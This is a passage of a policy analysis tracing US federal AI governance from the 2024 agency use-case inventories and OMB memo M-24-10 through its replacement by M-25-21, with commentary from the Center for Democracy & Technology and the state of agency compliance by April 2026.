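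The December total was more than double the number of uses agencies reported in 2023, which was 710 according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* or 757 according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Federal chief information officer Martorana (2025) wrote in *AI in Action* that agencies had more than doubled their use of AI. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries was more careful, telling Nextgov/FCW that the growth reflected both more AI and better documentation of existing systems, as quoted in Washington Technology's *Agencies report over 1,700 AI use cases* (2024).

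Anex-Ries's reading is more convincing, because an entry in the inventory may not be a working system. In December, the Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses, 271, but only 104 were in operation, according to its *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory*. Another 16 had been retired, and the rest were at earlier stages. The totals also leave out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most research.

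### Extensions and unfinished safeguards

According to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, OMB extended the December 1 deadline for 206 (about 91%) of the 227 uses then labeled as affecting rights or safety. Agencies most often wanted more time to conduct independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB considered how each agency would limit the risks in the meantime and whether turning off the system would interrupt critical services.

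Martorana wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases," but 206 of the 227 uses, about nine in ten, received one. She also reported that by December 16 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Both sets of figures could be right, because a system needed an extension if it lacked even one required practice. At most 45 uses could still have lacked an impact assessment, and at most 68 an independent evaluation. Even if no use lacked both, that would explain at most 113 of the extensions. The others may have been for different practices, or for work that agencies finished after requesting more time in the fall.

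Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way for people to appeal the result or opt out. Many people affected by the rest apparently had no established way to challenge them. Those uses may still have complied with the memo, which required human review only where practicable and allowed exceptions to the opt-out.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had 145 of the 227 uses, so these government-wide percentages mostly reflect one department. The government's summary also did not include the total number of waivers.

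### CDT's view of the 2024 inventories

In the comments quoted by Washington Technology, Anex-Ries saw "important progress" because some inventories contained much more information than before. But agencies still documented their AI inconsistently and explained little about how they judged a system's risk. These were two of the problems CDT had asked OMB to fix a year earlier.

The Department of Homeland Security's inventory shows that improved questions could still go unanswered. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that the department reported using personally identifiable information in 23% of its entries but did not answer the question in another 63%, mostly for new or retired projects. CDT had proposed required fields to prevent such omissions.

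Some agencies may not have known the answers. Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* quotes Varoon Mathur, who had coordinated the inventory at the White House, as saying of outside vendors that "a lot of the time we don't know what they're doing." A stricter form would not help much if the agency never got the information from its vendor, which is why CDT had also pushed for better contracts.

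CDT published separate analyses of the inventories, including Anex-Ries's *Exploring the 2024 Federal AI Inventories* in April 2025, whose subtitle refers to "Key Improvements, Trends, and Continued Inconsistencies." In a later brief on inventories at all levels of government, Anex-Ries cited that analysis as evidence that inconsistent reporting was a common problem. Anex-Ries went further than CDT's 2023 proposals in the brief, asking agencies to publish their cost-benefit analysis and a plan for shutting a system down if it caused harm. Anex-Ries also warned against listing only high-risk systems, because California agencies had reported no such systems despite clear evidence that they were using them.

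## How did CDT respond when the order and memo were withdrawn?

CDT responded mildly at first. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, it pointed out that he had supported similar safeguards in his first term, and it kept making that argument while OMB rewrote M-24-10. When the new memo came out in April, CDT thought it kept the most important rules but doubted that agencies would follow them. A year later, several large agencies had not shown that they were following them.

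### Trump revokes the order

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in Executive Order 14148, which also revoked Biden's Executive Order 14091 on racial equity (Friedler and Selbst, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, 2025). Young had taken M-24-10's definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" from Executive Order 14091.

M-24-10 stayed in force for ten weeks after Trump revoked the order. As Brookings (2025) noted in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not undo what agencies had done under the order. OMB had also based the memo on two statutes. On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" national policy and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on purchasing, M-24-18. OMB issued both replacements on April 3, ten days late.

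CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told MeriTalk that agencies had already put significant time into the guidance the order called for, and that this work was "largely in line with the priorities" Trump had set in his first term. She thought it was in everyone's interest to keep adopting AI responsibly, with or without the order.

The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, saying it stifled innovation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the growth in agencies' reported uses of AI while the order was in force. It applies better to the order's reporting requirements for AI companies, which were never part of M-24-10.

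### CDT's comments on the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also called for a national AI Action Plan. CDT (2025) sent the government its suggestions on March 14, while OMB was still revising M-24-10. It based its argument on documents from Trump's first term. Executive Order 13859 (2019) had called for public trust in AI and the protection of civil liberties, and Executive Order 13960 (2020) had set principles for federal agencies' own use of AI. CDT argued that NIST, both parties in Congress and companies such as Google and Microsoft had since accepted much the same principles.

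CDT recommended six practices for federal agencies:

- Identify high-risk uses and apply stronger safeguards to them.
- Test systems before and after deployment, including for bias against protected groups.
- Keep the Chief AI Officers, their interagency council and the agencies' governance boards.
- Follow existing privacy and security rules, and guard against new risks that AI creates.
- Ask the public for feedback, for example through hearings and meetings with affected groups.
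- Disclose uses of AI in the inventories, and offer notice and an appeal to people affected by high-risk systems.

CDT also wanted the Justice Department to accept that people accused of a crime should be told when AI generated evidence or leads against them. It asked for an independent overseer for national security systems, within the executive branch and with access to classified information.

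CDT argued largely on grounds of efficiency, warning that agencies could waste tax dollars on "snake oil" tools and that a biased policing tool could send investigators after the wrong suspect. This argument gave Trump's officials reasons to keep the safeguards without defending Biden's policies. The argument also had some legal force, because Congress had written the inventory requirement into law and told OMB to draw on the principles of Executive Order 13960.

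The approach had drawbacks, though. CDT's section on federal agencies does not mention Biden's order or M-24-10, even though M-24-10 had required the Chief AI Officers and governance boards that CDT wanted to keep. Executive Order 13960 protects civil rights, but Friedler and Selbst point out that its principles do not mention equity. CDT's six practices also set no deadline, no limits on waivers and no duty to stop using a system that fails its tests. M-24-10 had all three, which gave its other requirements their force, and CDT had argued at length for stricter limits on waivers in 2023. CDT may have thought such details belonged in OMB's memo rather than a national plan.

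CDT was much less conciliatory about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk. It noted "with deep alarm" reports that DOGE was using AI to help decide on layoffs and spending cuts. The public did not know how DOGE protected the sensitive data it could access, or whether AI was driving its decisions. CDT could therefore say that DOGE was violating the transparency principle in Trump's own first-term order.

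The White House published the plan in July 2025. OMB had replaced M-24-10 three months earlier, only 20 days after CDT sent its comments.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

Russell Vought, OMB's director under Trump, issued the new memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Its rules are about a third shorter than Young's, but much of the structure is the same.

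| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Presumed uses | Two lists of 14 | One list of 15 |
| Examples kept | Medical diagnosis, facial recognition in policing, detecting benefits fraud | The same |
| Examples dropped | Election integrity, education, cloned voices, emotion detection, child custody, monitoring public housing tenants | Not listed |
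| When a listed use counts | The AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | The AI is "a principal basis" for the decision |
| Who can decide that a listed use does not qualify | The Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official," who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing; OMB can ask to see the decision |
| Minimum practices | 15, including six only for rights-impacting AI | 7 |
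| Bias | Test for disparities between groups; reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Describe plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination; monitor for possible violations of civil rights law |
| Notice of adverse decisions, and opt-outs | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer decides; public summary | Same grounds, same decision-maker, public summary |
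| Pilots | No exemption in real-world conditions | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year | April 3, 2026 |
| Non-compliant uses | Agency must stop | Agency must stop |

The rules can still cover a use that was dropped from the list. For example, an AI system that decides who gets student aid can be high-impact because the definition includes access to education, but officials now have to reach that conclusion themselves.

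The change in the test for listed uses may matter more than the shorter list. M-25-21 applies the same test to listed uses as to any other, so the list adds much less than it used to. The presumption would still cover the hypothetical fraud tool if its score alone held up a payment. If the score only reordered the investigators' queue, the agency could argue that the presumption never applied.

The agency would also have less to do about bias, because M-25-21 does not explicitly require it to compare the tool's results across groups. Friedler and Selbst found that OMB had removed the words "equity" and "bias" altogether. They thought OMB more likely meant to weaken the protections than to cut passages made redundant by merging the two categories.

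Executive Order 14281, in which Trump rejected disparate impact as a theory of discrimination, adds to their concern. Disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than others, and it doesn't require proof of intent. Algorithms often discriminate in this way. An agency that followed Trump's view of the law could find a large gap between groups in its tool's error rates and conclude that the gap was not unlawful discrimination.

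M-25-21 still requires agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate." But without a duty to notify people, a claimant might not learn that software had flagged the claim, and would have little reason to question the score.

CDT lost the one request that OMB had fully adopted in 2024. The new list includes access to public housing but no longer mentions monitoring tenants. CDT may have gained something on alternatives to AI, since every impact assessment must now compare the expected benefits with "existing agency processes." Young's requirement had not covered every assessment. But Vought dropped her requirement that agencies show AI to be better suited to the task.

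### How much did the new memos weaken the rules?

Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT called it "encouraging" that OMB still told agencies to address AI's risks, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government*. Anex-Ries said the new memo kept the core requirements on paper, including governance structures and stronger safeguards for high-risk systems, but that it "remains to be seen" whether agencies would follow it faithfully. Anex-Ries was most worried about DOGE.

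OMB did not immediately answer FedScoop's question about how the memo applied to DOGE. The memo's text suggests that it should have covered DOGE. Its definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, where Trump had placed DOGE, and its list of presumed uses includes firing federal employees. If AI was a principal basis for choosing whom to lay off, the minimum practices should have applied by April 2026.

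Brookings also saw more continuity than change, and thought agencies' investments in AI governance would keep their value from one president to the next. M-24-10 had already required public disclosure of waivers, though Brookings described the requirement as new.

Friedler and Selbst reached a similar conclusion about the structure of the rules but criticized what had happened to civil rights. Friedler had contributed to M-24-10 as a White House official, so she knew it well and had a stake in its legacy. They argue that any government with general principles for AI needs a document that turns them into specific steps but leaves room for agencies as different as the Interior Department, which uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, and the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses it to assess suicide risk. They also mention simpler reasons for the continuity. Some of the same officials had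 worked on AI policy in earlier administrations, and OMB probably did not want to repeat the work of drafting a memo and taking public comments.

These explanations make it hard to credit CDT's March comments for the parts of M-24-10 that survived. The memo already contained most of the practices CDT recommended, and Vought's staff reused much of its text.

The harshest assessment was of the new purchasing memo, M-25-22. In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, Goodman (2025), a law professor at Rutgers, wrote that it "all but erases" its predecessor. Biden's OMB had tried to use federal contracts to shape the wider market. If agencies demanded risk assessments and continuous testing from vendors, those practices might become standard for other customers too. Goodman found that M-25-22 did little of this. It no longer required vendors to align with NIST's risk framework, or generative AI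 products to label synthetic content and filter out abusive material. Goodman approved of the memo's stronger measures to keep agencies from being locked into one vendor's products.

Goodman went too far in saying the testing requirements were gone. Friedler and Selbst quote M-25-22, under which contracts "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. Goodman's broader point still holds, because those practices are weaker and the memo does less to improve the market.

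M-25-22 also included two changes close to what CDT had wanted in 2024. It barred vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent, a restriction M-24-10 had only advised agencies to consider. It also gave the General Services Administration (GSA) 200 days to build an online collection of purchasing tools, including sample contract language. CDT had asked for a standard questionnaire for vendors and could reasonably see the collection as a step toward one. As Brookings pointed out, though, OMB's memos do not bind contractors directly, so agencies have to write the requirements into their contracts or the purchasing regulations.

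### Who met the April 2026 deadline?

Vought's deadline was four months after December 1, 2025, when the longest extensions under M-24-10 would have expired. Agencies got an extra 16 months for the 21 rights- or safety-impacting uses that had no extension in December 2024.

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 41 agencies reported AI uses in 2025, up from 21 in 2023. Nine of the 41 were reporting for the first time. OMB also counted 41 agencies in the 2024 inventory, so unless the two counts used different methods, at least nine agencies that reported in 2024 did not report in 2025.

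In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB told agencies to label each AI use as pre-deployment, pilot, operational or retired. A retired system had to stay on the list for one more year. The labels affected how M-25-21's minimum practices applied, because the memo exempts qualifying pilots and an agency does not need to finish the practices for a system it has not deployed.

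FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, which include helping to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards.

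Other agencies' claims did not match their inventories. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete and monitoring procedures were still in development. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was operating a high-impact use that did not yet meet all the requirements, so under M-25-21 the agency should have stopped using it.

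Agencies removed some uses from the high-impact category, including two Microsoft Copilot products at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a records management system at the EPA. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, reclassifying a system is easier than testing it, and M-25-21 no longer requires a formal risk assessment before an agency does so.

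Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed a waiver. In 2023, CDT had feared that agencies would overuse waivers, but this had not happened, at least in public. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that waivers could become more common and were "worth paying attention to."

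The Departments of Homeland Security (DHS), Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. DHS had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse for missing a deadline everyone knew was coming.

The lack of information from DHS was especially serious because of Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. In 2023, CDT had asked for the list of presumed uses to name face scans in immigration enforcement. By 2026, Mobile Fortify was classified as high-impact, but the public still could not see whether DHS had completed the safeguards that this classification required.

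Anex-Ries criticized the agencies more strongly than in April 2025, calling it "pretty concerning" that some still struggled to report progress on practices they had been working on since March 2024. Without the safeguards, Anex-Ries said, agencies had no real way to check whether some of their riskiest tools worked.

### Gaps in the guidance

OMB's guidance was also incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 26, examined how well it dealt with privacy. GAO asked 12 experts at a three-day meeting to identify the main problems, then compared the guidance with ten of them. The guidance addressed two, improving the workforce's skills and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections. It did not fully address the other eight or specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider. GAO recommended that OMB update its guidance or help agencies share what they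 had learned. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

CDT had raised a similar issue a year earlier, warning that AI could leak sensitive information and create data flows that are hard to assess. The Trump administration did not create this gap, since M-24-10 had not focused on privacy either. According to Friedler and Selbst, this was partly because some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was sufficient.

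Anex-Ries reviewed the first year of M-25-21 for CDT in April 2026. In an April 22 post summarizing the findings, CDT said that agencies were adopting AI rapidly, but "often with fewer resources, unclear requirements, and ideological pressures," and that the result was "progress on paper, but gaps in practice."

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also found the requirements hard to follow. Agencies and vendors had to combine the AI memos with existing purchasing rules, and it was not obvious when during a purchase they should assess the risks. If an agency waits until after it signs the contract, the vendor may have no obligation to supply the test results the agency needs.
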